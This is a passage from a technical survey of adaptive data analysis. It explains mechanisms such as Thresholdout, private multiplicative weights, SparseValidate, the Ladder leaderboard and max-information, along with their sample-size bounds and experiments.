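The drawback is that each estimate uses only t points instead of n. Feldman and Steinke give the example of estimating the lowest loss that any model in a family can achieve. A search on a small chunk overfits that chunk, so the estimated loss is too low. Their error bound can be better or worse than the one from adding noise to a search on the full sample, depending on the family and the population.

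### Noise in proportion to a query's spread

A year later, Feldman and Steinke obtained a similar gain with a simpler mechanism in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2018). As Blanc describes it, the mechanism returns the sample average plus Gaussian noise whose size depends on the query's standard deviation. Differential privacy does not permit this directly. For example, if one person in a sample of 10,000 has a disease, the sample has almost no variance, but removing that person changes the average by as much as any single record can.

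The analysis rests on *average KL stability*, which considers the effect of removing a typical data point instead of the most influential one. Let s² be the variance of q over the sample. Removing xᵢ moves the sample average by (q(x) − q(xᵢ))/(n − 1). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average privacy loss is the square of this shift divided by 2σ². Averaging over all n points gives

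average loss = s² / (2σ²(n − 1)²)

If σ is a fixed multiple of s, the s² cancels, and every query reveals the same small amount. (The size of the noise also depends slightly on the data, which adds a little to the loss.) These losses add up over k queries and limit the mutual information between the sample and the transcript. The best balance between noise and overfitting makes both about s·k^(1/4)/√n, so that

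n ≈ s²·√k/α²

A query about a condition that affects 1% of people has a variance of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a condition that affects half of them. The query about the rarer condition needs about 1/25 as much data for the same absolute error, although another error term dominates for very rare conditions.

A guarantee that holds on average is weaker than one that holds for every data point, and here the weaker guarantee requires more data to make the failure probability β small. Blanc reports that the sample size grows in proportion to 1/β, so cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 0.5% takes ten times as much data. With the median algorithm, the same improvement increases the sample size by only logarithmic factors.

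### Sampling from the sample

Blanc showed that a mechanism can do without added noise altogether. To answer a statistical query q, it does the following:

1. Draw v points at random, with replacement, from the sample.
2. For each drawn point z, toss a coin that lands heads with probability q(z), and count heads as a vote of 1 and tails as 0.
3. Return the share of votes that are 1.

The share varies from one draw to the next, and this variation serves as the noise. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/v), where p is the sample average of q and v is the number of votes. When q is the accuracy of a classifier, this equals the standard deviation of q divided by √v, so the noise automatically has the right size for each query. With n data points and k queries, v is about n/√k. For 100,000 data points and a thousand queries, that is about 3,200 votes, and the answer to a query with p = 0.5 has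 a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The mechanism reads only the sampled points for each query, so it is also faster than computing the full average.

Blanc proves that a sample size of order √(k·ln(k/β)·ln(1/β))/α² is enough to keep the error on each query within α√(q(P)(1 − q(P))) or α², whichever is larger. The mechanism is simple, and the required sample size grows only slowly as β shrinks. For the same error bound on every query, Blanc credits the best result to Yuval Dagan and Gil Kur (2022), who add noise from a specially built bounded distribution and need about √(k·ln(1/(αβ)))/α² data points.

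The underlying theorem covers any query that takes w random points from the sample and returns one of r possible outputs. The answers to k such queries have mutual information with the sample of at most

4·k·w·(r − 1)/n

For a single vote, w is 1 and r is 2, so each vote reveals at most 4/n. The limit has to depend on r, the number of outputs, because the algorithm that publishes a random record also reads only one data point. For that algorithm, r is the number of possible records, which makes the limit useless.

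Votes are not usefully differentially private. If q is 0 on every point of one sample and 1 on a single point of its neighbour, a vote of 1 is impossible on the first and has probability 1/n on the second. No ε can cover that case, so δ would have to be at least 1/n for each vote. As with variance-scaled noise, the proof works with averages over the data points, where these rare revealing votes have little effect. A separate argument then turns the average guarantee into one that holds with high probability.

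Blanc sees this as a step towards practical use. Analysts who would never use a noise mechanism can still remember to take small random subsamples and look at coarse results, and algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent already subsample their data. The second condition, coarse results, is harder to meet. A gradient with thousands of coordinates has an enormous number of possible values, and the theorem guarantees little for it unless it is first reduced to a few bits.

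### Exponentially many queries from a public guess

In all these mechanisms the sample size grows with √k, so a million queries need about 30 times as much data as a thousand. *Private multiplicative weights*, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2010, replaces √k with log k. It exploits the fact that answers to different queries are related, so after many queries the next answer is often predictable.

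The mechanism keeps a guess D at the distribution of the data, which the analyst may see in full. Let |X| be the number of possible data points. At first, D gives each of them the same probability 1/|X|. For every query q, the mechanism then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes q(D), the answer that the guess implies, and compares it with the sample average, with noise added to the comparison.
2. If the two are close, it returns q(D).
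3. If they are not, it returns a noisy sample average and corrects the guess. If q(D) was too high, it multiplies the probability of each possible data point z by exp(−η·q(z)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If q(D) was too low, it uses exp(+η·q(z)).

Only a limited number of corrections can occur. Measure the distance from the sample to the guess by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at most ln|X| at the start and never negative. Leaving the noise aside, a correction after an error of at least α, with η = 4α, lowers this distance by at least 2α². The number of corrections is therefore at most

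ln|X| / (2α²)

If each data point consists of 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a million possible data points, and the limit at a tolerance of ten percentage points is 693 corrections. This limit does not depend on the number of queries.

With suitable noise, a comparison that finds no large error costs almost no privacy, a fact that the reusable holdout also relies on. The √k rule then has to cover only about log|X|/α² corrections instead of k answers. Each can have ε₀ ≈ α²/√(log|X|), and keeping the noise below α across all k comparisons gives

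n ≈ √(log|X|)·log k/α³

Bassily and colleagues derive this bound, which contains log k/α³ where the earlier bound of Dwork and colleagues had log^(3/2)k/α^3.5. The extra factor of 1/α, compared with plain noise, makes the method a poor choice for analyses with few queries. In the example with 20 attributes and a tolerance of ten points, it needs less data than plain noise only beyond about 200,000 queries, assuming the hidden constants are equal.

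Running time is the more serious obstacle. The mechanism stores a probability for every possible data point and goes through the whole list for each query. This is practical for a million entries, but 100 yes-or-no attributes produce about 10³⁰, and the list for photographs is far longer. The analogous method for low-sensitivity queries is even slower, since its running time grows with the number of possible samples, |X|ⁿ. Hardness results discussed later indicate that no algorithm can avoid such long running times in general.

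### Choosing a mechanism by the rounds of adaptivity

Many real analyses ask a lot of queries in few rounds, and for these the worst-case bounds are looser than necessary. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* compares two error bounds for k queries on n samples. Gaussian noise gives an error of order k^(1/4)/√n regardless of the number of rounds, while a suitable mechanism achieves r·√(log k)/√n with r rounds. Using the second bound requires knowing r before the analysis starts, so the paper presents AdaptFun, a tool that computes an upper bound on r from the code of an analysis.

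AdaptFun draws a graph with one node for each line of the program that assigns a value to a variable, and marks the nodes that send a query to the mechanism. An arrow runs from one node to another if the value at the first can affect the value at the second, directly or by deciding which branch of the program runs. Each node has a weight, which is the largest number of times its line can run. AdaptFun works this out from the program's loops. The number of rounds is the largest number of queries on any route along the arrows that visits no node more often than its weight allows.

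Suppose a program loops over k features, computes each one's correlation with a label, and uses the sum of the correlations in one last query. The query in the loop runs k times, but no arrow leads from it back to itself, because no correlation affects the next. The longest route therefore contains two queries, and the tool counts two rounds instead of k + 1. When the arrows do form a cycle, as in gradient descent, the tool multiplies the number of queries on the cycle by the smallest weight along it.

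The limit was exact or nearly exact for most of the 25 test programs. It was about twice as high as it should have been for a loop that alternates between two branches, because the tool assumes that either branch could run every time. The tool took less than a second on most programs, including nearly all the short ones, but 85 minutes on one with 46 lines. It did not finish on three programs with many nested loops, so the researchers used a faster, coarser version for those.

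AdaptFun picks a mechanism by comparing √k with r·√(log k). It recommends data splitting if √k is much larger, Gaussian noise if √k is much smaller, and Thresholdout, the algorithm behind the reusable holdout, if the two are close. The researchers call this a rough heuristic. It favours splitting more than their theorems justify, because the bound for Gaussian noise contains k^(1/4) rather than √k. For 1,000 queries in five rounds, √k is 32 and r·√(log k) is 13, so the heuristic recommends splitting, even though k^(1/4) is 5.6, less than 13.

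They then ran 17 analyses on randomly generated data, setting each program's size parameters to 10 and to 1,000, and measured the root-mean-square error under every mechanism. The table shows four of these results.

| Program and size | Exact answers | Splitting | Gaussian noise | Thresholdout | Tool's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round feature weighting, 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 | Splitting |
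| Logistic regression by gradient descent, 1,000 | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.014 | 0.210 | Gaussian noise |
| Search for the best of many options, 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.40 | 3.41 | 1.29 | Thresholdout |
| Repeated queries, 10 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 6.01 | 1.89 | Gaussian noise |

The tool's choice was the best one in most cases, and for gradient descent it cut the error by a factor of 15. In the two-round program, splitting and Gaussian noise were almost equally good, which is expected from the theorems because 2·√(log k) is 5.3 and k^(1/4) is 5.6. In the small program with repeated queries, the tool recommended the worst of the four options, and the noise made the error eight times as large as with no protection.

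## The reusable holdout: checking many results and revealing few

An analyst can usually predict a model's holdout score roughly from its training score, so checking the holdout set is informative mainly when the two differ. Dwork and colleagues built the *reusable holdout* on this observation in 2015. The analyst has unrestricted access to the training set but can use the holdout set only through an algorithm that compares each query's average on the two sets. If the averages are close, the algorithm returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with noise added.

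In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) presents the method as an alternative to preregistration, which he considers too restrictive for modern data analysis. He adds that users don't need to understand differential privacy, because they submit a query and get back a number, as with an ordinary holdout set.

### Thresholdout line by line

The main version of the algorithm, *Thresholdout*, takes a training set, a holdout set of n points, a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, which is the number of times it may return a holdout average. Below, Lap(b) means a fresh draw of Laplace noise with scale b.

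1. Draw γ from Lap(2σ). The noisy threshold is T + γ.
2. When a query q arrives, look at the budget. If B is below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise draw η from Lap(4σ), and check whether the training and holdout averages of q differ by more than T + γ + η.
4. If they don't, return the exact training average. B and γ stay as they are.
5. If they do, return the holdout average plus noise from Lap(σ), reduce B by 1 and draw a new γ.

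(The introduction to the paper has a noisy *training* average in step 5. The pseudocode and the proof use the holdout average, and only that version corrects a misleading training score.)

Suppose T is four percentage points. A classifier gets 91% of the training photographs right and 89% of the holdout photographs. The difference is two points, so Thresholdout returns 91%. Ignoring the noise, the analyst knows that the holdout score is between 87% and 95%. Another classifier has memorised part of the training set and scores 99% there but 88% on the holdout set. The difference is 11 points, so Thresholdout returns a number near 88%, and the budget falls by one.

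The training average needs no noise because the analyst could have computed it themselves. The analyst learns about the holdout set only from the result of the comparison and the occasional correction.

### Why agreements cost almost nothing

The comparison in steps 1 to 3 uses the *sparse vector technique*, a differential privacy method for finding the few queries in a long sequence whose values exceed a threshold. In Thresholdout, the value is the gap between the two averages. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) describes an older use with the same structure, in which a mechanism derives an answer from past answers and computes a new one from the data only if the derived answer is too far off. Private multiplicative weights also works this way.

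A thousand comparisons lose less than a thousand times as much privacy as one, because all the comparisons since the last correction share the same γ. A query's noisy gap is its gap minus η. If the first j − 1 queries agree on a holdout set x and query j does not, then the noisy threshold is at least as high as each of the first j − 1 noisy gaps and lower than the noisy gap of query j.

Now change one holdout point to get a neighbouring set x′. Every gap moves by at most 1/n. In the worst case, the earlier gaps all rise by 1/n and the gap of query j falls by 1/n. Raising γ by 1/n keeps all the earlier queries below the threshold. Lowering the η of query j by 2/n keeps that query above it. With these two shifts, x′ produces exactly the same results as x. The density of Lap(2σ) changes by a factor of at most exp(1/(2σn)) under a shift of 1/n, and the density of Lap(4σ) by at most exp(2/(4σn))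 under a shift of 2/n. The probability of the whole sequence therefore changes by a factor of at most

exp(1/(2σn)) · exp(2/(4σn)) = exp(1/(σn))

The number of agreements does not appear in this bound because a single shift of the threshold accounts for all of them. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes ignoring the queries below the threshold as causing essentially no privacy loss. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) contains a machine-checked proof of privacy for queries fixed in advance. The proof also tracks the largest noisy value among the queries so far.

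The argument allows only one disagreement for each draw of γ, so Thresholdout has to draw a new one after every correction. The noisy holdout average in step 5 costs a further 1/(σn) by the ordinary analysis of the Laplace mechanism. Under the sum rule, B corrections thus make the whole interaction differentially private with

ε = 2B/(σn) and δ = 0

With a small positive δ, the √k rule gives a second bound that grows with √B instead of B.

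Disagreements do add to the privacy loss, and attempts to avoid this have failed. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, examined a family of algorithms whose designers had claimed that the privacy loss did not depend on the number of agreements or disagreements. They found an error in the published analysis and showed that these algorithms are not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. Other researchers had already applied the algorithms to feature selection and to generating synthetic data.

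### The guarantee

For k queries, a tolerance α and a failure probability β, Dwork and colleagues set

T = 3α/4 and σ = α/(96·ln(4k/β))

If the holdout set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − β every answer that Thresholdout gives is within α of the population average. Thresholdout also uses its budget only on queries whose training average is wrong by at least α/2, so an analyst whose training averages are all more accurate than that never runs out.

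The proof divides the tolerance α into three parts. If α is ten percentage points, the threshold takes 7.5 points, and noise in the comparison and overfitting to the holdout set take at most 1.25 points each. A transfer theorem for δ = 0 guarantees the limit on overfitting, provided that the total ε is at most α/8. The same figures ensure that a disagreement uses up budget only when the training average is wrong by at least five points, because the noisy gap must exceed 7.5 points and at most 1.25 of those can come from noise and 1.25 from the holdout set's own error.

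Multiplied out, the constants in the theorem require

n ≥ 1,536·B·ln(4k/β)/α²

or, by way of the √k rule,

n ≥ 61,440·√( B·ln(16k/(αβ)) )·ln(4k/β)/α²

and either one is enough.

The bounds depend only logarithmically on the number of queries k, so k can be exponential in n. The number of corrections B is more limited, though under the second bound it can grow almost as fast as n². Hardt's announcement gives the method's limit as roughly the square of the holdout size, but this limit applies to corrections, and there can be far more agreements. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method for confirming hypotheses, criticises the reusable holdout for this quadratic limit on bad hypotheses.

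### What the constants require

With a tolerance of ten percentage points, a thousand queries, β = 0.05 and a single correction, 4k/β is 80,000 and its logarithm is 11.29, so σ is 0.000092. The first bound is 1,536 × 11.29/0.01, or about 1.73 million holdout points. The second is about 268 million, so the first applies.

Splitting the data needs only 530,000 data points, and the best earlier bounds for Gaussian noise need even fewer. The proof is loose in places. It bounds the chance that Laplace noise exceeds t times its scale by exp(−t/2), although the true value is exp(−t). Correcting this doubles the permissible noise and halves the requirement to about 870,000, which is still more than splitting needs.

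The comparison changes for longer analyses:

| Queries (k) | Data splitting | Thresholdout, B = 1 | Thresholdout, B = 10 | Thresholdout, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 1.7 million | 17 million | 173 million |
| 10,000 | 6.4 million | 2.1 million | 21 million | 209 million |
| 1,000,000 | 875 million | 2.8 million | 28 million | 280 million |

With one correction, Thresholdout starts to need less data than splitting at about 3,250 queries, where both need about 1.9 million points. From there, each extra query requires very little extra data. Doubling the holdout set from 1.73 to 3.47 million points raises the number of queries from a thousand to 80 million.

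Each correction adds substantially to the number of holdout points required, which grows in direct proportion to B throughout this table. For a million queries, the bound with √B becomes the smaller one only when B exceeds about 35,000, which takes nearly 100 billion holdout points. The quadratic limit therefore applies only to datasets larger than anyone will use in practice. By the method of Jung and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise to every answer would require about 10 million points for a million queries. With these constants, Thresholdout requires fewer points only if the analyst needs at most three corrections in a million queries. A modern analysis of Thresholdout would presumably narrow this gap, since the bounds for Gaussian noise improved a great deal after 2015.

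The large neural networks that people now train often fit their training sets almost perfectly. If a network gets every training photograph right but only 85% of new ones, the gap exceeds the threshold at every check, and each check uses one unit of the budget. A thousand such checks need B = 1,000, which requires 1.7 billion photographs.

Dwork and colleagues point to a way around this by noting that the training average is only a guess and that the theorem holds for guesses from any other source. A developer could set aside a second dataset, use it freely to score models, and let Thresholdout compare those scores with scores on the protected holdout set. Scores on the second dataset would start out unbiased and become less reliable gradually as the developer reused it, so corrections would be needed much later. They also mention a one-sided version that corrects only when the training score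 is too high, which saves budget if scores that are too low are acceptable.

The analyst has to choose k, B and the threshold T before starting. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data to continue. A small T gives more precise answers but triggers more corrections, and with a large T the analyst can't tell whether an improvement of two points is real.

### Two experiments on synthetic data

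Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on an analyst much like Freedman's. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 points, and each point had 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the first experiment every label was a fair coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time.

The analyst computes each attribute's correlation with the label on the training and holdout sets, and keeps the attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 1/√n (here 0.01) in absolute value. That threshold is one standard deviation of the correlation under pure noise. From the remaining attributes, the analyst takes the k with the strongest training correlations and combines them in a vote, weighting each by the sign of its correlation. This procedure is careful by everyday standards, since every attribute it uses has passed a test on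 held-out data.

With 500 attributes, the measured accuracy is over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout set, so comparing the two scores would not have exposed the problem. These are averages over 100 runs, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point.

A short calculation gives the same figure. A noise attribute passes the test with probability 2 × 0.159², or about 5%, so roughly 500 of the 10,000 pass. Their holdout correlations average 1.53 standard deviations, or 0.0153. Over 500 attributes, these correlations shift the vote towards the correct label by 7.6, while the vote has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The holdout accuracy is then Φ(7.6/22.4), or 63%. As in the majority-vote attack, the vote adds up the tiny biases of many attributes.

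When the same analyst obtained the holdout correlations through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. Dwork and colleagues also computed the final classifier's true score on the holdout set, which the analyst never sees, and found essentially no overfitting there. A noise attribute's correlations on the training and holdout sets typically differ by about 0.014, well below the threshold of 0.04. Thresholdout therefore returns the training correlation nearly every time, and the selection uses hardly any information from the holdout set. Its reported accuracies can still be off by up to four percentage points, because it returns the training score whenever that score is within 0.04 of the holdout score.

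An algorithm that hid every real pattern would pass this test too, so in the second experiment 20 of the attributes have a mean of +0.06 for one label and −0.06 for the other. Each alone predicts the label correctly 52.4% of the time, and a vote of all 20 is right about 60.6% of the time. Thresholdout let the analyst find a good classifier and again prevented overfitting. But the signal was easy to find, because with 10,000 points a correlation of 0.06 is six standard deviations from zero.

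Neither experiment tests the theorem, because Dwork and colleagues set the noise rate to 0.01 and used Gaussian noise where the proof uses Laplace noise. They write that the values in the proof are not meant to be used directly. With 10,000 holdout points, a thousand queries and one correction, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the smallest tolerance it covers is more than 100 percentage points.

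De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, make the same criticism in a footnote, calling the published plots an idealised illustration. They also found that the results depend heavily on a preprocessing step that the accompanying code performs but the original paper does not discuss.

### A rival without noise

De Stefani and Upfal calculate that Thresholdout needs about 3.7 million holdout points to answer ten queries with one correction, a tolerance of 0.05 and 90% confidence. (They print the tolerance as 0.5, but their arithmetic uses 0.05.) Splitting the data would need about 10,600 points for the same queries.

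Their alternative, RadaBound, returns exact averages without added noise. It tracks the *Rademacher complexity* of the queries so far, which measures how well the best of them matches a random assignment of plus and minus signs to the data points. When this becomes too large for the chosen tolerance, RadaBound stops. In tests with 4,000 holdout points and an analyst who added features one at a time, it stopped before the error exceeded the tolerance, sometimes only just before.

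De Stefani and Upfal claim that this protection holds for any adaptive sequence of queries, but the majority-vote attack is a counterexample. With 10,000 photographs and 1,000 random classifiers, RadaBound's estimate of the overfitting is about five percentage points. At a tolerance of eight points and 95% confidence, RadaBound would still be answering queries when the analyst submitted the vote, and would return the vote's exact holdout score of 60%, ten points above its true accuracy. The complexity measure treats the vote as just another query, although the analyst built it from the answers to all the others. RadaBound may work well for analysts who behave like the one in the experiments, but it can't replace a guarantee that holds for every analyst.

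### How Thresholdout performs beyond its proof

Rogers and colleagues ran Thresholdout on the mostly non-adaptive query sequences they used for Guess and Check. With more than 5,000 data points, it answered all 40,000 queries with an actual error below ten percentage points. Gaussian noise did not achieve this accuracy even on the largest dataset they tried. The best proven bounds gave no guarantee for either method at these sizes.

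They also tried to make Thresholdout fail on 5,000 data points, first by adapting their most damaging single query to it, then with attacks from the impossibility proofs that use several adaptive queries. The error stayed far below the proven limit, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The same kind of attack had brought the error close to the limit for Gaussian noise. Either the bounds for Thresholdout are very loose, or there is a more damaging attack that nobody has found.

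Guess and Check can guarantee some of this good behaviour. On datasets of at least 8,000 points, it answered close to a hundred times as many queries with guesses from Thresholdout as with guesses from Gaussian noise, with every margin valid at 95% confidence. The analyst also doesn't have to fix the number of corrections beforehand.

In tests of the AdaptFun tool, Thresholdout did little better than exact answers for gradient descent, although Gaussian noise worked well.

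### Medical test sets and the need for a guard

Most of the interest in using Thresholdout has come from medicine, where test data are scarce. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, a review of research that links medical images to genetics, suggests the reusable holdout for projects that cannot set aside several test sets. Alexej Gossmann, who works on evaluating medical algorithms, told Diagnostics World News (2019) that high-quality test data with reliable diagnoses are limited and that collecting more may be unethical, which tempts developers to reuse an old test set.

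Gossmann, Aria Pezeshk and Berkman Sahiner adapted Thresholdout in 2018 to report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. On its research page *Performance evaluation methods evolving artificial intelligence AI enabled medical devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows simulations in which five kinds of learning algorithm are repeatedly modified, retrained and tested on the same fairly small test set. When developers see the exact scores, the measured AUC climbs well above the true one. Thresholdout reduces this bias but makes the scores more uncertain. Rogers and colleagues note that the guarantees for the AUC version require "unrealistically large" datasets, so for a small test set the evidence that it works comes from simulations.

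*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats each proposed change to a medical algorithm as a hypothesis to test, and controls the chance of approving even one unacceptable change across the tree of changes a developer might propose. It assumes that developers do not deliberately use earlier results to overfit, in order to keep enough statistical power with small samples. Thresholdout's theorem does not make this assumption, which is one reason it needs much more data.

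Thresholdout protects a holdout set only if nobody can access the data in any other way. Innolitics' *How to Avoid $100k AI/ML Mistake*, a consultancy's advice to makers of medical software, reports that often anyone on a development team can open the test data at any time, with no record of when or why. It quotes FDA guidance that recommends a "firewall" between the developers and the detailed test results. It also estimates that a replacement test set costs $100,000 to $500,000. For the same reason, teams that use the same holdout set must share one budget. If two teams each run their own copy of Thresholdout on the set and then share their results, they can obtain twice as many corrections as either budget allows.

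## Revealing fewer bits instead of adding noise

Thresholdout needs noise because its guarantee comes from differential privacy. In the same 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues gave a second argument that requires no noise and relies only on the number of different answers the analyst could have received.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose that an algorithm A reads the sample x and outputs one of N possible values, and that the analyst uses the output to choose the next step. For each value y, let R(y) be the set of samples on which the step chosen after y goes wrong, for example because its query overfits. Assume that every one of these steps would have been safe if the analyst had fixed it in advance, so that Pr[x ∈ R(y)] ≤ β for each y. Then:

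1. If the chosen step goes wrong, x is in R(y) for y = A(x), and so in at least one of the N sets.
2. By the union bound, Pr[x ∈ R(A(x))] is at most the sum of Pr[x ∈ R(y)] over all y.
3. Each of the N terms is at most β, so Pr[x ∈ R(A(x))] ≤ N·β.

An output of b bits has 2^b possible values, so each bit at most doubles the probability of failure. When two steps are composed, the first with N₁ possible outputs and the second with N₂, the pair has at most N₁·N₂ possible outputs, so the numbers of bits add.

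Doubling sounds expensive, but the failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls exponentially with n. For a statistical query chosen after the analyst has seen b bits, the margin of error is

α = √( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points if no bits are revealed, 2.3 for ten bits, 6.0 for a hundred and 18.7 for a thousand. Ten bits give the same margin as a thousand classifiers fixed in advance, because ten bits can single out one of 1,024. The majority vote depends on a thousand yes-or-no facts, so its margin is 18.7 points. The earlier argument about the tree of possible questions was of the same kind, with each exact score revealing about 13.3 bits.

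The proof works for any kind of failure, including a false positive in a significance test, and it doesn't require independent data points. But the significance threshold it requires can be too strict to be practical. Freedman's first regression reveals 50 bits, one for whether each of the 50 predictors passes the screen. To keep the false-positive rate of the second F-test at 5%, he would have to require a p-value below 0.05/2⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

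Even a score rounded to the nearest ten points has 11 possible values, or about 3.5 bits, and the total number of bits revealed grows in proportion to the number of queries. Revealing much less requires the average answer to carry far less than one bit, which is possible if the analyst can nearly always predict the answer.

### SparseValidate

In *SparseValidate*, which Dwork and colleagues built on this idea, the analyst asks yes-or-no questions about the whole holdout set, phrased so that "yes" means that a result has failed validation. The algorithm answers truthfully and stops after k questions or B failures. Before question i, the analyst has seen i − 1 answers, of which at most B were "yes". The number of such answer strings is

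ℓᵢ = C(i−1, 0) + C(i−1, 1) + … + C(i−1, B) ≤ k^B

where C(i−1, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers were "yes". If any fixed question would produce a false alarm with probability at most β, the adaptively chosen question i does so with probability at most ℓᵢ·β. For the last of 1,000 questions with a budget of ten failures, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible strings. That amounts to 78 bits, compared with 999 if every string were possible.

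The analyst can ask almost any question. For example, they might ask whether variable selection picks roughly the same variables on the holdout set as on the training set, or whether a complicated model has similar parameters when fitted to each set. Unlike the transfer theorem, SparseValidate is not limited to low-sensitivity queries, but the analyst has to choose questions that rarely fail.

When a check fails, the analyst doesn't learn the right value. Dwork and colleagues suggest either keeping separate data for corrections or letting a failed check return one of L values. The second option multiplies the number of strings by at most L^B, and with it SparseValidate can do the same job as Thresholdout.

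An algorithm can return the training average if it is within 7.5 percentage points of the holdout average, and otherwise correct it by returning the holdout average rounded to a whole point. If every holdout average is within 2.5 points of the truth, every answer is within the tolerance of ten points, and a correction occurs only when the training average is wrong by at least five. Thresholdout gives the same guarantees. For 1,000 queries, ten corrections and 95% confidence, a union bound over all possible histories shows that about 89,000 holdout examples are enough, whereas the theorem for Thresholdout requires 17 million. For a million queries, the figures are 150,000 and 28 million.

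The counting bound grows in proportion to B, and Thresholdout's √B bound overtakes it only at budgets in the billions.

### The Ladder

The same argument applies to competition leaderboards. The competition platform Kaggle publishes test examples without their labels. Participants submit predicted labels, and Kaggle scores them on one part of the test set for a public leaderboard and on the rest for the final ranking. When Blum and Hardt studied the problem in *The Ladder* (2015), Kaggle limited how often participants could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. This rounding does not protect any test set of fewer than ten billion examples against the majority-vote attack.

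Blum and Hardt ask for less than an accurate score for every submission. Their leaderboard only has to show, at every moment, roughly the lowest true error rate among a participant's submissions so far. The mechanism, called the *Ladder*, has a step size η and keeps a current best score R, which starts at infinity. For each submission it does the following:

1. Compute the error rate on the leaderboard data.
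2. If this is below R − η, set R to the error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise leave R unchanged.
3. Report R.

A participant who fails to improve by a full step sees the old score again. Since R lies between 0 and 1 after the first submission and falls by at least η each time, it can change only about 1/η times. The whole history follows from the rounds in which R changed and its new values, so k submissions have at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories. By the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality,

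Pr[ some reported score is off by more than ε + η ] ≤ 2·(4k/η)^(1/η + 2)·exp(−2ε²n)

A small step makes the score more precise but allows more changes, and each change reveals roughly log k bits. Overfitting is then of order √(log k/(ηn)). Setting this equal to η gives an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 labels, 95% confidence and the best choice of η, the bound is about 16 percentage points for a thousand submissions and 19 for a million. These margins are too wide to rank real competitors, but they hold whatever strategy participants use. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can have an error below the order of √(log k/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. They leave open the gap between this lower bound and their upper bound.

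No efficient mechanism can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries from n data points. The Ladder avoids this limit by not giving an estimate for every submission. The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if someone holds M accounts, the Ladder needs about M/ε³ data points, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the error within ε. Blum and Hardt's more cautious design runs one copy of the Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

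For practical use, Blum and Hardt replace η with a step that adapts to the data. A new submission must beat the old best by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, over the test examples, of the difference between the two submissions' losses. This resembles a paired significance test at the 15% level. They call it a heuristic because the usual theory of the test does not apply to adaptive submissions.

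They tried this version against the majority-vote attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels. With Kaggle's method, the reported error rate fell far below the true 50%. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected for the best of k random submissions, even after they adapted the attack to use only submissions that had lowered the score. Random submissions set a new record only about log k times in k attempts, so the attacker has few votes to combine.

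Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking, with two entries swapped in the private top ten and three rearranged in the public one. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so this test shows that the Ladder does no harm in such cases. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild in practice because analysts who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

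### Max-information

Short outputs and private outputs protect against overfitting in different ways. A single bit can reveal whether a particular person is in the sample, so a short output isn't necessarily private, while a noisy average can be private even though it has infinitely many possible values. Dwork and colleagues introduced *max-information* to analyse chains of steps that include both kinds of output. It measures how much an output can change the probability of a sample.

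The max-information between the sample x and an output y is the smallest b such that, for every possible sample s and every possible output y,

Pr[x = s | y] ≤ 2^b · Pr[x = s]

So with three bits of max-information, no output makes any sample more than eight times as likely as before. The approximate form allows rare exceptions. Let x* be a fresh sample, drawn independently of y. The *β-approximate max-information* is the smallest b such that, for every set O of pairs of a sample and an output,

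Pr[(x, y) ∈ O] ≤ 2^b · Pr[(x*, y) ∈ O] + β

The set O can describe any bad outcome, such as "the query chosen after y overfits the sample". Classical statistics bounds its probability for the fresh sample x*, and max-information limits how much higher the probability can be for the sample the analyst used.

An algorithm has max-information b if the bound holds for every distribution of samples, including distributions whose data points depend on one another. This strict requirement makes composition work. For two steps with outputs y₁ and y₂,

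Pr[s | y₁, y₂] / Pr[s] = ( Pr[s | y₁] / Pr[s] ) · ( Pr[s | y₁, y₂] / Pr[s | y₁] )

The first factor is at most 2^b₁. In the second factor, the sample follows its distribution conditional on y₁. The second algorithm's bound holds for that distribution too, so the factor is at most 2^b₂, and the total is at most b₁ + b₂ bits. In the approximate form, the exceptional probabilities β₁ and β₂ also add. Post-processing cannot increase max-information.

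An algorithm with short outputs has low max-information. If it has N possible outputs, those with probability below β/N have a total probability of at most β, so the definition of β-approximate max-information can treat them as exceptions. Any other output y has probability at least β/N, and its probability given any sample s is at most 1, so Pr[y | s]/Pr[y] is at most N/β. By Bayes' rule, Pr[s | y]/Pr[s] equals this ratio, so the β-approximate max-information is at most log₂(N/β).

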